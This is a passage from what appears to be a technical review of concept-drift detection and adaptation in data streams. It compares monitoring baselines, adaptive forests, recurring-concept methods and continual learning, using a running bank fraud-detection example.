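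In this system, an ordinary count looks high if a disease has gradually become more common. A past outbreak raises the baseline and can hide a new one, as happened when Legionnaires' disease increased in the Bronx during the same weeks of the year as an increase in 2009. Recent counts are also incomplete because reports arrive late, while counts from earlier years are complete. Levin-Rector and colleagues removed linear trends, replaced extreme past counts with the average from other years, and repeated each analysis over the next four weeks as more reports arrived.

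During a 12-week evaluation, these changes revealed 20 clusters that the original system missed. Waiting for late reports accounted for 17 of them, removing past outbreaks for two, and correcting a downward trend for one. The share of missed clusters fell from 24% to 11%. However, there was no independent list of real clusters, so Levin-Rector and colleagues counted a signal as real if no known bias could explain it. That test favours a system designed to remove those biases. The result about late reports is especially relevant to the bank, because this month's fraud count leaves out frauds that cardholders have not yet noticed and will look low beside last year's complete count.

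A seasonal baseline works poorly when the general level changes from year to year. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* (Nekorchuk, Gebrehiwot and colleagues, 2021) covers 47 districts in Ethiopia. Cases of the main type of malaria fell from about 350,000 in 2013 to 105,000 in 2018, then doubled to 210,000 in 2019. The 2019 figure was only 20% above the average for the previous five years.

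The study compared three kinds of method on the 2019 outbreaks:

| Method | Outbreaks detected | Alarms that matched an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Short moving baselines (EARS) | 80–100% | 25–40% |
| Thresholds for each week of the year | 57–100% | 16–61% |
| Seasonal models, most with a trend (Farrington) | 20–100% | 16–100% |

The best Farrington settings exceeded 70% on both measures. That may be optimistic, because Nekorchuk and colleagues compared 204 settings on the same outbreaks. They also identified the outbreaks with their own method, which adjusts for seasons and trends as the Farrington models do. The UK Health Security Agency uses a model of this type, which fits five years of weekly counts with a linear trend and a seasonal pattern, and gives past outbreaks less weight (*Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*).

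### Starting again after an alarm

DDM and ADWIN both reset their baselines, keeping only recent data after an alarm. With a reset, the bank would get only one alarm about the increase in travel. In the example of slowly rising errors, if each new baseline equals the error rate at the time of the alarm, the alarms come on days 30, 60 and 90, at error rates of 8%, 11% and 14%. Each alarm indicates a rise of only 3 points, so the bank needs a record of the original 5% to see that the error rate has nearly tripled.

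Resetting after a false alarm replaces a good baseline with a shorter, noisier one. It also makes a returning concept look new. *What Changed?* (2026) resets the reference window after each alarm but tracks recurring concepts separately. On insect sensor data with five known change points, it found that the first, third and sixth segments had almost the same relation between inputs and labels. This matched the temperatures the experimenters had set.

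| Baseline | What it shows well | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Slow drift and total change since the start | New changes after a harmless permanent one |
| Moving | Abrupt changes | Slow drift |
| Seasonal | Departures from the usual yearly pattern | Changes that resemble a past outbreak or follow a long decline |
| Reset after each alarm | Separate changes, one after another | Total change since the start and the return of old concepts |

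### Running a slow and a fast average together

The bank can also compare a fast average with a slow one. *NEWMA* (Keriven, Garreau and Poli, 2018) develops this idea to detect abrupt changes without storing old data or knowing the normal value in advance. Its detector updates two EWMAs of the same data with different weights and raises an alarm when the difference between them is too large. The paper proves that comparing the two EWMAs is equivalent to comparing a weighted average of the most recent values with a weighted average of everything older. For weights of 0.2 and 0.05, the recent average covers the last nine values.

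When errors rise by 0.1 points a day, the fast average trails by 0.4 points and the slow one by 1.9, so the two settle 1.5 points apart. This gap is smaller than the 1.9 points between a single day's error rate and the slow average, but if the daily noise is independent, the gap's standard deviation is only about a quarter as large. The bank could therefore lower the threshold from 3 points to about 0.7 and keep it at the same number of standard deviations. The alarm would then sound on about day 18.

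Even so, a rise of less than about 0.05 points a day would never trigger the alarm. The same averaging would also improve the fixed baseline. If the bank compared the fast average with the original 5%, the alarm would sound on about day 14, and any steady rise would eventually trigger it.

### Cycles that match the window

Even with unlimited data and an alarm for the slightest difference, a drift detector can miss some changes. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) identifies these changes for detectors that repeat their comparison at every moment. Two adjacent sliding windows of equal length miss any cycle that takes exactly one window length, because each window always contains one full cycle. A fixed reference misses such a cycle only if the cycle's average matches the reference. A growing reference, which includes all data so far, misses changes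 only if they occur within its initial period and average out to the distribution that follows. Simulation results matched these predictions with one exception.

Combining detectors helps because a change goes undetected only if all of them miss it. For example, a bank could run a fixed baseline alongside a moving one.

These blind spots can also be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand varies between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. Their detector picked out weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly picked out the leak when it used one-week windows.

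Hong also reports that no detector found periodic disturbances to the robots' sensors, and argues that the ups and downs of these disturbances cancel out. However, the comparison with steady drift is uneven because, at the same strength setting, a steady drift grew to 700 times the height of the periodic disturbance by the end of a full test.

### Where does the past end?

Using two windows requires deciding where to divide the data. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl argue in *The Window Dilemma* that this choice determines what drift a detector finds. In their example, the data come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that moves from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Ideally, a detector would compare the first distribution with the last. But each lasts only briefly, so the detector divides the 100 steps into an older and a newer part.

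The table shows what it would find at three dividing points if the mean moved smoothly.

| Dividing point | Older part: mean (standard deviation) | Newer part: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 0.5 (1.0) | 5.5 (2.8) |
| Step 50 | 2.5 (1.8) | 7.5 (1.8) |
| Step 90 | 4.5 (2.8) | 9.5 (1.0) |
| True first and last distributions | 0 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |

A division near one end describes that end well and the other badly. A division at the midpoint produces two parts that overlap by about 16%, although the true first and last distributions hardly overlap. Wherever the division falls, the means of the two parts differ by 5, which is only half the true change.

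An abrupt change has a correct dividing point, but the bank rarely knows where it is. Suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after the first 800 of the last 1,000 predictions. Dividing them in half gives error rates of 10% and 14%, so the jump looks less than half as large as it was. ADWIN reduces this problem by trying many dividing points, although none is correct when the change is smooth.

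Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl conclude that drift detection is "ill-posed", because in practice nobody can check most alarms against true change points. They add that better accuracy after an alarm doesn't prove that the alarm was right, since retraining on recent data may help anyway.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* is less pessimistic. It agrees that a bad division can hide drift but cites theoretical work suggesting that the chance of choosing one is essentially zero. It also shows that drift is equivalent to a statistical dependence between the data and their time of arrival, a definition that needs no dividing point. It is therefore meaningful to ask whether anything changed, but the size and date of the change are much harder to establish. A bank should not treat the time of an alarm as the time of the drift. The result about bad divisions is also less reassuring for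 cycles, because people often choose windows of a day or a week, the lengths of the most common cycles.

### When the model recovers before the alarm

A fixed classifier keeps making errors after a harmful drift, but many stream classifiers continue to learn, so their error rate may return to normal before a detector has enough evidence to raise an alarm. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, studied this problem with an Adaptive Random Forest, a group of ten decision trees that vote on each prediction.

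The forest adapts after each example by updating the information in its trees' leaves, which are the ends of their branches. Each tree also has its own ADWIN detector. When the detector gives a warning, the forest trains a new tree in the background. If the detector then confirms the drift, the new tree replaces the old one.

A separate monitor receives the forest's errors and is supposed to alert people. In the main experiment, this was a CUSUM detector, which adds up errors in excess of a fixed normal rate. Suppose a drift raises the error rate by Δe, the burst of extra errors lasts for W examples, and the detector's tolerance is δ. The expected evidence by the end of the burst is

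(Δe − δ)W

The monitor raises an alarm when its total reaches a threshold λ. This λ is the H from the earlier description of CUSUM, not the weight in an EWMA. The total tends to fall again once the forest has recovered.

With a jump of 0.33 and a tolerance of 0.01, a burst of 60 examples adds about 19 to the total evidence on average, but the total might reach a threshold of 25 by chance. If the total starts at zero, the paper's formula guarantees a miss at least 95% of the time only for thresholds above about 34.

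A larger jump adds more evidence per example, but it also makes the forest recover faster. The average peak evidence rose from about 5 for very small jumps to about 33 for jumps of 0.19 to 0.25, then fell to 19 for a jump of 0.50. Very large drifts can therefore be harder to detect than moderate ones. Minato and colleagues simulated drifts by moving a decision boundary, as in the earlier example with two normal inputs, and tried three thresholds:

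| Threshold λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 | Detected fewer than 1% of drifts |
| 25 | Missed all jumps below 0.11, 8% near 0.33 and 96% at 0.50 |
| 8 | Reliable for jumps above 0.15, but with many false alarms on noisy data |

A Page-Hinkley test, whose baseline is a running mean, also failed on large jumps. At a threshold of 25, it detected every jump between 0.09 and 0.25 but none of 0.50. Jumps in the popular SEA benchmark never exceed 0.21, which may explain why earlier researchers did not notice the problem.

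To find out what removed the evidence, Minato and colleagues replayed the streams with parts of the forest switched off. When ordinary leaf updates were counted first, they absorbed 98.6% of the error signal, and the first tree replacement absorbed only 0.7%. Another order might give different figures. Replacements still affected detection, because even a small loss can prevent an alarm when the evidence is close to the threshold. At a threshold of 50 and a jump of 0.33, the monitor detected 49 of 100 drifts without any replacements, 18 with only the first one and none with all of them.

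The failure affects detectors that need errors to accumulate. On simulated financial data, Page-Hinkley detected none of 1,080 drifts with the adaptive forest, but 932 with a single tree that had no internal detector. EDDM detected none with the forest and 882 with the tree. Minato and colleagues argue that DDM and the EWMA chart have the same weakness, but they report no results for either. The argument is less convincing for the EWMA chart, which has a short memory and can raise an alarm after a few errors in a row.

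ADWIN and KSWIN avoid this failure because they compare windows instead of accumulating excess errors. ADWIN detected 1,063 of the 1,080 drifts, but its test has to run often enough. By default, the Python library River runs the test once every 32 examples. A monitor with that setting missed more than half of the simulated jumps above 0.35, because the forest's own detectors ran after every example. When the monitor also ran after every example, it missed fewer than 5% of jumps above 0.30. KSWIN found every drift in the financial data, where the classifiers made no errors before the drift. On streams with some errors from the start, it gave eight or nine false alarms per 1,000 examples.

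On noisy data, the adaptive forest can cause too many alarms instead of too few. It sometimes replaces trees unnecessarily, and the new trees make extra errors until they have learned more. On one insect dataset with a single real transition, Page-Hinkley raised 86 alarms with the adaptive forest and seven with a single tree.

One remedy is to monitor a model that adapts less. When Minato and colleagues tested a forest without internal detectors, Page-Hinkley detected 913 of the 1,080 drifts. However, after the largest simulated jump, this forest was about 24 percentage points less accurate than the adaptive one.

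The bank could avoid that loss by making its decisions with the adaptive model and keeping a frozen copy as a reference. After a harmful drift, the copy's error rate would stay high and the evidence would keep growing. For a jump of 0.33, the evidence would reach a threshold of 25 after about 80 examples and one of 50 after about 160. Minato and colleagues did not test a frozen copy alongside the adaptive model, so these figures come only from the formula.

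A frozen copy is another fixed baseline and has the same drawbacks. After a permanent change, the alarm would keep sounding even though the live model had adapted, so the bank would have to replace the copy after each alarm. Replacing it every week instead could hide slow drift. Comparing the two models' error rates would also help explain an alarm. If only the copy's has risen, the live model has adapted. If both have risen, the data may have become harder to predict or the live model may be failing to keep up.

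The experiments assume that each label arrives before the next prediction. If labels take a month, a fraud classifier cannot start learning a new pattern until a month after it appears. The burst of errors would last at least that long, which should give the monitor ample evidence, though the quick labels from investigators could shorten the burst. When labels arrive quickly, a missed alarm may do little harm to accuracy because the model has already recovered, but the bank's investigators would still want to know that fraudsters had changed their methods.

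## How can past data and old models help a learner adapt?

After an alarm, the bank still has to decide which old payments and classifiers to keep using. It wants a classifier that adapts quickly to new fraud patterns but still works if the old ones return, and these aims can conflict. The methods below are ordered roughly by how much of the past they keep, from least to most.

### Resets, windows and fading weights

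In a reset, the system discards the old classifier and trains a new one on data from after the alarm, or after the warning if the detector gives one. This only helps if the old classifier is worse than one trained on very little data. In the earlier example of a moving boundary, the old model is still far better than guessing after a small move, so a reset would lower accuracy at first. After a large move, the old model does little better than guessing, so a reset loses almost no accuracy.

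A learner recovers slowly from a reset when one class is rare. A thousand of the bank's payments contain about three frauds, too few to learn from. The bank would need a full day's payments to collect 290 frauds, and about a month to get most of their labels. It could keep the old frauds and discard only the old genuine payments, but then the classifier would also learn tactics that fraudsters have abandoned.

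With a sliding window, the system forgets continuously by retraining on the last n examples and dropping the rest. Nearest-neighbour classifiers do this almost automatically. They store recent examples and label a new one by a vote among the most similar, so an old concept stops affecting predictions once its examples leave the store. Gradual down-weighting keeps every example but multiplies its training weight by a constant factor below one at each step. The best window length or factor balances noise, which grows when the model relies on fewer examples, against lag in adapting to change.

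All three methods track new data but retain old knowledge only briefly. If the weight of past data is multiplied by 0.99 each day, one December's payments have less than 3% of their original weight when the next December begins.

### Replacing part of a model

When one kind of payment changes, some of what the classifier has learned may still be valid. Parts of a decision tree are easy to replace because each branch handles a separate group of inputs.

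The stream version of a decision tree is Domingos and Hulten's Hoeffding tree. It starts as a single leaf and counts the labels and feature values of the examples that reach it. At intervals, it compares the features by information gain, a measure of how much a split would reduce uncertainty about the label. It splits the leaf when the best feature leads the runner-up by more than

ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / (2n))

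where n is the number of examples at the leaf, δ is the accepted risk of choosing the wrong feature, and R is the range of the gain, which is 1 for two classes. With δ = 10⁻⁷, a lead of 0.1 is enough after about 800 examples and a lead of 0.05 after about 3,200. The tree can then discard the examples and keep only the counts.

An ordinary Hoeffding tree never undoes a split, so a lasting drift can leave it with the wrong structure. The Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2009, puts an ADWIN detector at every node to monitor errors on the examples passing through it. When a detector finds a change, the tree grows an alternative branch from that node. The old branch keeps making the predictions while both branches learn from new examples. If the alternative becomes clearly more accurate, it replaces the old branch.

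*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (Read, 2018) describes the process as cutting the branch and letting it regrow.

Suppose the bank's tree first splits payments into foreign and domestic, and a new scam raises the error rate on foreign payments from 10% to 20%. Only a tenth of payments go abroad, so the overall error rate rises by one percentage point, which the detector at the top of the tree may take a long time to detect. The detector on the foreign branch measures the full ten-point rise. Based on the earlier estimate for ADWIN after 1,000 examples, it needs about 450 more foreign payments to detect the change, or about 4,500 payments in total. The domestic branch stays the same. But if the change affects the top node, the tree may have to replace almost everything.

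Gomes and colleagues' 2017 Adaptive Random Forest, used in the earlier monitoring experiments, applies the same idea to whole trees. When a tree's errors cross a loose threshold, a warning starts a background tree, which replaces the original if the errors cross a stricter threshold. Until then, the background tree trains on every new example but does not vote. Votes from more accurate trees count for more.

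When a label arrives, each tree trains on the example a random number of times, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 6. Each leaf also considers only a random subset of the features, so the trees differ.

The background tree is useful because it begins to learn before there is enough evidence to confirm a change. But if the alarm comes only 200 examples after the warning, the new tree may not have split yet. Repeated training speeds up splitting by counting those 200 examples as about 1,200, but the repeats add no new information, so the risk of a bad split is higher than δ implies.

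Both methods mainly track new data. They keep old branches or trees that are still accurate, which helps in gradual drift when the old concept keeps reappearing. But they discard a tree once they replace it, so they have to relearn its concept if that concept returns.

### Ensembles that reweight their members

An ensemble can reduce the vote of a classifier that has become less accurate instead of deleting it. Dynamic Weighted Majority (DWM), by Kolter and Maloof (2003), halves a classifier's weight whenever it makes a mistake. It then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and deletes any classifier whose weight is below a threshold such as 0.01. If the ensemble as a whole was wrong, DWM adds a new classifier with a weight of 1. It can make these changes only at every p-th example to limit the effect of noise.

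Suppose the bank has three classifiers, and a payment that A labels genuine turns out to be fraudulent.

| Classifier | Weight before | Prediction | After halving | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Genuine | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | Fraud | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.125 | Fraud | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| D (new) | – | – | – | 1 |

The ensemble wrongly voted "genuine" by 1 to 0.375. After the update, B and C have a combined vote of 0.75 against A's 1. If A made the same kind of mistake again, B and C would outvote it even without D. D has a full vote although it has trained on only one fraudulent payment, so it could briefly make the ensemble less accurate.

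A classifier that makes seven more mistakes than the best one at these updates has a relative weight of 0.5⁷, or about 0.008, and DWM deletes it. The surviving classifiers also keep training on every new example, so even an old one gradually loses the concept it first learned. DWM therefore mainly tracks new data.

Learn++.NSE, which Elwell and Polikar published in 2011, protects old knowledge better. It trains one classifier on each batch of data, never changes it afterwards, and in its basic form never deletes it. When a new batch arrives with labels, the algorithm tests the existing ensemble on it. Examples that the ensemble got wrong receive weight 1, and the others receive weight E, the ensemble's error rate. If E is 0.2, the 20% of examples that it got wrong make up 56% of the total weight. Each classifier k then has a weighted error ε_k, capped at ½ for older classifiers, which the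 algorithm converts to

β_k = ε_k / (1 − ε_k)

It averages a classifier's β over all batches since its creation, with more weight on recent ones, and weights the classifier's vote by ln(1/β̄_k).

For example, a classifier that the bank trained last December might have a weighted error of ½ in November, so β = 1 and its vote based on that month alone would be ln 1 = 0. When holiday shopping returns, its error falls to 0.1 and β falls to 1/9. If the new batch counts three times as much as November's and the bank ignores everything earlier, the average β is ¾ × 1/9 + ¼ × 1 = 1/3, which gives a vote of ln 3, or about 1.1. The classifier regains its influence without retraining. The new batch alone would give a vote of about 2.2, so averaging slows the return but stops one lucky batch from having too much effect.

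This protection requires a pool of classifiers that grows with every batch. The votes also depend on recent labels. If the bank gets December's labels in January, it will not give last December's classifier more influence until just after the holidays.

### Recognising a concept that has returned

Methods for recurring concepts store each concept separately and switch between them. Relearning a concept takes computing time, and predictions are worse until it is complete, according to Suárez-Cetrulo, Quintana and Cervantes (2023) in *A survey on machine learning for recurring concept drifting data streams*. They also distinguish periodic recurrences, which come at regular intervals, from irregular ones. A bank could load its holiday classifier on a fixed date, but for an irregular recurrence it would have to work out from the data which concept has returned.

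The usual approach compares recent data with each stored concept only after a drift detector raises an alarm. If one is similar enough, the system reuses its classifier. Otherwise, it starts a new one. Halstead, Koh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* that if the detector misses a change, the right classifier may stay unused. Their method, SELeCT, checks every stored concept after every example.

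SELeCT stores a classifier for each concept together with a list of summary statistics, such as the mean of each input and the variance of the labels. It computes the same statistics for a recent window and measures how similar they are to each stored list. Because some concepts are noisier than others, the same similarity can be stronger evidence for one concept than for another. SELeCT therefore records the usual range of similarities while a concept is active and calculates how likely the current value would be if that concept had returned.

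It multiplies this likelihood by a prior probability based on past switches. Suppose the bank has left its "ordinary shopping" concept ten times, eight times for "holiday shopping" and twice for "summer travel". If the recent data have a likelihood of 0.2 under the holiday concept and 0.5 under the travel concept, and the bank ignores the chance that nothing has changed, the products are

- holiday: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
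- travel: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

so the holiday concept has a probability of about 62%, even though the travel concept fits the data better. SELeCT always keeps a small prior for switches that it has never seen, since otherwise they could never happen.

The learner switches to another concept only if that concept's average probability over recent windows exceeds the current one's by more than a Hoeffding bound, much as a Hoeffding tree waits for such a difference before splitting. When Halstead and colleagues removed this test, the stored classifiers matched the true concepts much less closely, because noise kept causing switches.

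Their experiments used seven datasets with known concepts, and each concept appeared three times. They mainly compared SELeCT with FiCSUM, which uses the same summary statistics but searches its store only after an alarm. They measured accuracy corrected for chance, κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect predictions. On streams they generated from random decision trees, SELeCT had a κ of 0.50 and FiCSUM 0.35. A system that was told the active concept 100 examples late reached 0.56. On one set of insect data, SELeCT scored 0.94 and FiCSUM 0.92 when changes were abrupt. The gap grew when changes were gradual, to 0.87 against 0.76 in the slowest test, which fits the argument about missed alarms.

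Halstead and colleagues also scored how closely each system's stored concepts matched the true ones. On the datasets with six concepts, DWM scored 0.29 and SELeCT scored 0.87 to 0.94. This comparison is unfair to DWM because the scoring treats it as a single concept covering the whole stream. That gives DWM a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/6, so it scores 2/7, or 0.29, however well it predicts. DWM's κ equalled SELeCT's on two of these datasets.

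Newer systems apply the same idea to robots. *SE-JEPA* (2026) reports a planning system that alternated between handling rope and granular material. It chose memories from the right material 98.9% of the time without labels for the materials. In *SPIRE* (2026), a controller went through four situations and then returned to the first, which it matched to its original memory 98.3% of the time. These conditions are favourable because the situations differ clearly and return almost unchanged. Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues note that a stored state may itself change. Holiday shopping, for example, differs somewhat from year to year.

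### What a wrong match costs

If a system fails to recognise a returning concept, it relearns the concept and stores a duplicate. To find duplicates, SELeCT measures how closely the probabilities of two stored concepts rise and fall together, and merges the concepts if the correlation is above 0.95.

A false match can do more harm. Suppose the holiday classifier is wrong on 30% of summer payments, while the right classifier would be wrong on 5%. If the bank uses the holiday classifier for 1,000 summer payments, it makes about 250 extra mistakes. If the classifier also trains on those payments, it will be less accurate when the holidays return. SELeCT limits the damage by setting a prior probability of switching back each time it switches classifiers.

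Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, tested how mixing two concepts in the same stored set affects accuracy. They used TabPFN, a neural network that predicts from a table of labelled examples without retraining, so they could store an old model as a set of up to 1,000 rows. On eight artificial streams with recurring concepts, using stored sets of 500 rows raised accuracy by 3.1 points over a system that reset after each alarm. When they moved the concept boundaries so that each change fell 200 rows into a set, many sets mixed two concepts, and accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with resetting. Splitting the same data at the concept boundaries restored the gain.

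The MICE method therefore tries to cut the stream where its concepts change, then tests whether an old set can replace a new one. If TabPFN has a 6% error rate on a new segment using that segment's own rows, and 7% using an old set, MICE merges the two sets because the difference is within its two-point limit. If the old set gives 12%, MICE stores the new segment separately. The test measures whether the old data give good predictions, which matters more than whether they look similar.

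MICE gives each stored set a weight proportional to exp(−10ℓ), where ℓ is the set's average log-loss on the latest labelled batch. Log-loss is a penalty that grows as a model gives the correct label a lower probability. For two sets with losses of 0.2 and 0.7, the weights are in the ratio e⁵ to 1, so the better set gets 99.3%. But on 29 real streams, the median gap between the best candidate and the next was only about 0.01, which would split the weight roughly 52 to 48. Small fluctuations can then change which set gets the most weight. To limit this effect, MICE mixes the result with predictions from a plain window of recent rows, based on how well each has done recently. It was at most 0.23 points less accurate than the window alone, compared with up to 2.3 points for a version without this mixing.

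### When an old concept is worth storing

A stored model saves only the cost of relearning, so it is worth little if relearning is quick. Wu and colleagues turned this into a formula. Suppose a concept returns for J batches. Let a_stored be the accuracy of the stored rows and a_j the accuracy after relearning from j new batches. If the stored rows come from a single concept and the best candidate is always clearly ahead, the average gain in accuracy is

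(1/J) Σ max(0, a_stored − a_j), with j running from 1 to J − 1

plus a small term for the first batch, when no new labels have arrived. If the stored accuracy is 95% and relearning gives 80%, 88%, 92%, 94% and then 95%, the differences are 15, 7, 3 and 1 points. Over ten batches the average gain is 2.6 points. Over 40 batches it is 0.65 points, because the saving is the same but the period is longer.

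In controlled tests, some concepts took 50 rows to learn and others more than 1,000. Those in the field's standard artificial streams took about 200, or two batches. On those streams, a window of recent data was only 17% to 51% accurate just after an old concept returned, while stored rows gave at least 99% accuracy. But resetting after an alarm gave 81% to 88% in the same batches, and over whole streams MICE was only 0.1 points better than resetting. The long window's poor accuracy therefore shows that forgetting the current concept is useful, but gives little evidence about the value of remembering old ones.

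Memory helped more with concepts that were hard to learn and returned often. On 72 new artificial streams of that kind, MICE beat resetting by an average of 5.2 points when each concept lasted 500 rows and 1.5 points when it lasted 2,000. On the real streams, one of its largest gains over a recent window was 4.7 points on Rialto, a stream with a daily cycle. For most of the others, a longer recent window was enough. A window of 3,000 rows needed about 2.5 times less computation than a version of MICE and was more accurate on 21 of the 29 streams, though MICE had higher average accuracy because of a few streams with sharp drift.

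### Keeping old knowledge in one model

A neural network can also adapt without resets or stored copies by taking a small training step after each new example. Read calls this continuous adaptation and argues that it suits most drift better than resetting, because the new concept usually resembles the old one, so the old parameters are a good starting point. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) gives some support for this with a monitor that predicts when a robot is about to fail and keeps refitting its final layer after deployment. On all five simulated test suites, this monitor ranked failures more accurately than one that reset when it detected drift. It also ranked them more accurately than a frozen monitor on four of the five.

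A network that adapts continuously tracks new data, but each update can overwrite what it learned earlier. Researchers have developed several ways to protect old knowledge from this catastrophic forgetting.

Replay mixes stored examples with new ones during training. *Foundation vs. Specialized Models* (2025) describes a common version that stores old inputs with the model's outputs for them, and uses reservoir sampling to fill a store of fixed size m. The first m examples all go in. After that, the n-th example enters with probability m/n and replaces one at random, so every example seen so far has the same chance of being in the store. A random sample of 10,000 of the bank's payments would contain only about 29 frauds, so the bank should keep a separate store for them.

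Even a small store of old examples can help. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) describes a network that was trained to predict airflow around one family of car designs and then adapted to another. Compared with adapting without replay, keeping 10% of the old examples reduced errors on the old designs by 16 to 21%, roughly half the 36 to 42% reduction from keeping all of them. *Attention-based Experience Replay Framework for Continual Learning of Agnostic Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lists drawbacks of replay, including storage, computing time, access to sensitive data, and the danger that old examples will swamp new ones.

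The amount of replay can depend on a historical baseline. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026) describes a system that outlines structures in heart scans. For each earlier task, the system compares its current score with its best past score. It smooths the shortfall with an EWMA and puts more weight on old examples as the shortfall grows, up to a limit. DDM similarly uses its best past error rate as a baseline, but to detect drift.

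A penalty on movement needs no stored examples. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, trains on new data but adds a cost for changing parameters that mattered for the old:

loss on new data + (c/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is the old value of parameter i, F_i measures how sensitive the old predictions were to it, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model has one parameter, whose best value was 0 for the old data and is 10 for the new data, where the loss is ½(θ − 10)². With the penalty added, the loss is lowest at θ = 10/(1 + cF). The parameter ends at 5 if cF = 1 and at 1 if cF = 9. A strong penalty protects old knowledge by preventing the model from fully learning the new concept.

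The penalty can also give little protection. In *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (2026), networks learned to recognise hand gestures from muscle signals in a series of tasks. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 1.8 to 5.8 points with replay and by 16 to 29 points with EWC, about as much as with no protection. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes a related method, which freezes a copy of the model before each new stage of training, measures how far the network's internal descriptions of old classes have moved from that copy, and then protects the classes that have moved most.

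Averaging a model's weights over time is gentler still. The system keeps a second set of parameters, an EWMA of the first, which smooths out the effect of individual noisy examples. But this preserves old knowledge only for a short time. If the newest parameters get a weight of λ = 0.01 at each step, parameters from more than 500 steps ago make up less than 1% of the average, and the average lags steady drift by 99 steps. Averaging the current model with a much older one would preserve more, but weight averaging is safest between nearby versions of one model. Two networks can make the same predictions with their internal units in a different order, and the average of their weights may then predict nothing useful.

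### When protection becomes harmful

Most of this work on forgetting assumes that the old answers are still correct, but under real drift they may not be. When the bank's fraudsters moved to domestic shops, the fraud rate fell from 2% to 0.5% abroad and rose from 0.10% to 0.27% at home. If the bank trains on equal numbers of old and new payments, the classifier will learn rates of about 1.25% abroad and 0.18% at home, which are wrong for both periods. A larger store of old examples would make its current predictions worse.

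Halstead and colleagues criticize continual-learning methods for usually letting the input determine which old knowledge applies. In a drifting stream, the same input may need different answers at different times. They compared SELeCT with CNDPM, a continual-learning method that adds new parameters for new tasks. CNDPM did significantly worse, even when SELeCT used the same kind of network. A single model can learn the different answers if its inputs include whatever distinguishes the concepts, such as a product number.

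Factories can often reuse what a model has already learned, because old configurations stay in production alongside new ones. Suppose a plant makes ten products in turn, in runs of 1,000 parts, and makes each product five times a year. If a quality-prediction model needs 200 inspected parts to relearn a product, a model that retains only the latest run will be unreliable for 10,000 of the 50,000 parts it checks each year. A model that retains every product will be unreliable for 2,000 parts in the first year and almost none afterwards, as long as the products and machines stay the same. With runs of 250 parts, the model that retains only the latest run would be unreliable for 80% of parts. Retaining what a model learned about a product has no further value if the plant stops making it.

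Industrial research describes the same problem. According to *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), models that predict weld quality fail when the welding configuration changes, because they are designed for stable data. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for visual inspection, suggests that better retention across products could avoid unnecessary retraining, but warns that a model that keeps learning can accumulate errors if nobody monitors changes in production. For semiconductor manufacturing, *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that updating a model with each new observation avoids repeated retraining but remains difficult because the process data are varied, irregular and drifting.

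Researchers at the engineering company Bosch and in Munich developed ReCL, a method that aims to preserve old knowledge without storing old data (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2024, *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*). It relies on the finding that training tends to push a network's parameters towards a state that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. ReCL can approximately reconstruct some of the old training examples from parameters in that state, and it then mixes them with the new data, as in replay. MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, lists a 2026 version that reports large gains on data from a high-volume Bosch machining process, streaming machine data and public image datasets. ReCL could suit a plant that still makes its old products but has not kept their records. It also raises a privacy concern for a bank that deletes old payments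 to protect its customers, because the bank's classifier may still contain enough information to reconstruct some of them.

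## Do drift-aware methods beat simple baselines?

Detectors, background trees and stored concepts all take computing time, and most of them need labels, so they are worth using only if they outperform simpler methods. The simplest baselines ignore the inputs. A majority-class classifier always predicts the most common label so far, and a no-change classifier repeats the last label. A slightly more demanding baseline is an ordinary classifier that is reset on a fixed schedule, such as every 60 examples, without checking whether anything has changed. If a detector can't beat this baseline, its alarms are no better than a fixed schedule for deciding when to reset.

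### When repeating the last label works

With two classes, the no-change classifier is wrong only when the label switches, so each run of the rarer label causes two mistakes, one when the run starts and one just after it ends. The majority-class classifier gets every label in the run wrong. No-change is therefore more accurate if runs of the rarer label average more than two examples, which means the rarer label is followed by itself more than half the time. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013) give this condition in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* and compare the two classifiers on several popular datasets.

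| Dataset | Share of rarer label | Chance that it repeats | Majority-class accuracy | No-change accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 42% | 83% | 58% | 85% |
| Flight delays | 45% | 53% | 55% | 58% |
| Ozone levels | 3% | 11% | 97% | 94% |

The no-change classifier, which repeats the last label, would be a poor baseline for the bank's whole stream because successive payments come from different cardholders. If 290 frauds are scattered among 100,000 payments, it makes about 580 mistakes, while the majority-class classifier makes 290. No-change would work much better on a single stolen card, where frauds come in bursts, but the bank usually learns the last label after the burst is over. The no-change classifier is therefore a realistic baseline only where labels arrive promptly.

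### How random alarms can raise accuracy

The Electricity dataset has 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales market between May 1996 and December 1998. A record is labeled "up" if the price is above its average over the previous 24 hours. Runs of "up" last about six records, or three hours. Long runs are partly a result of how the label is defined, because a price well above that average tends to stay there for a while.

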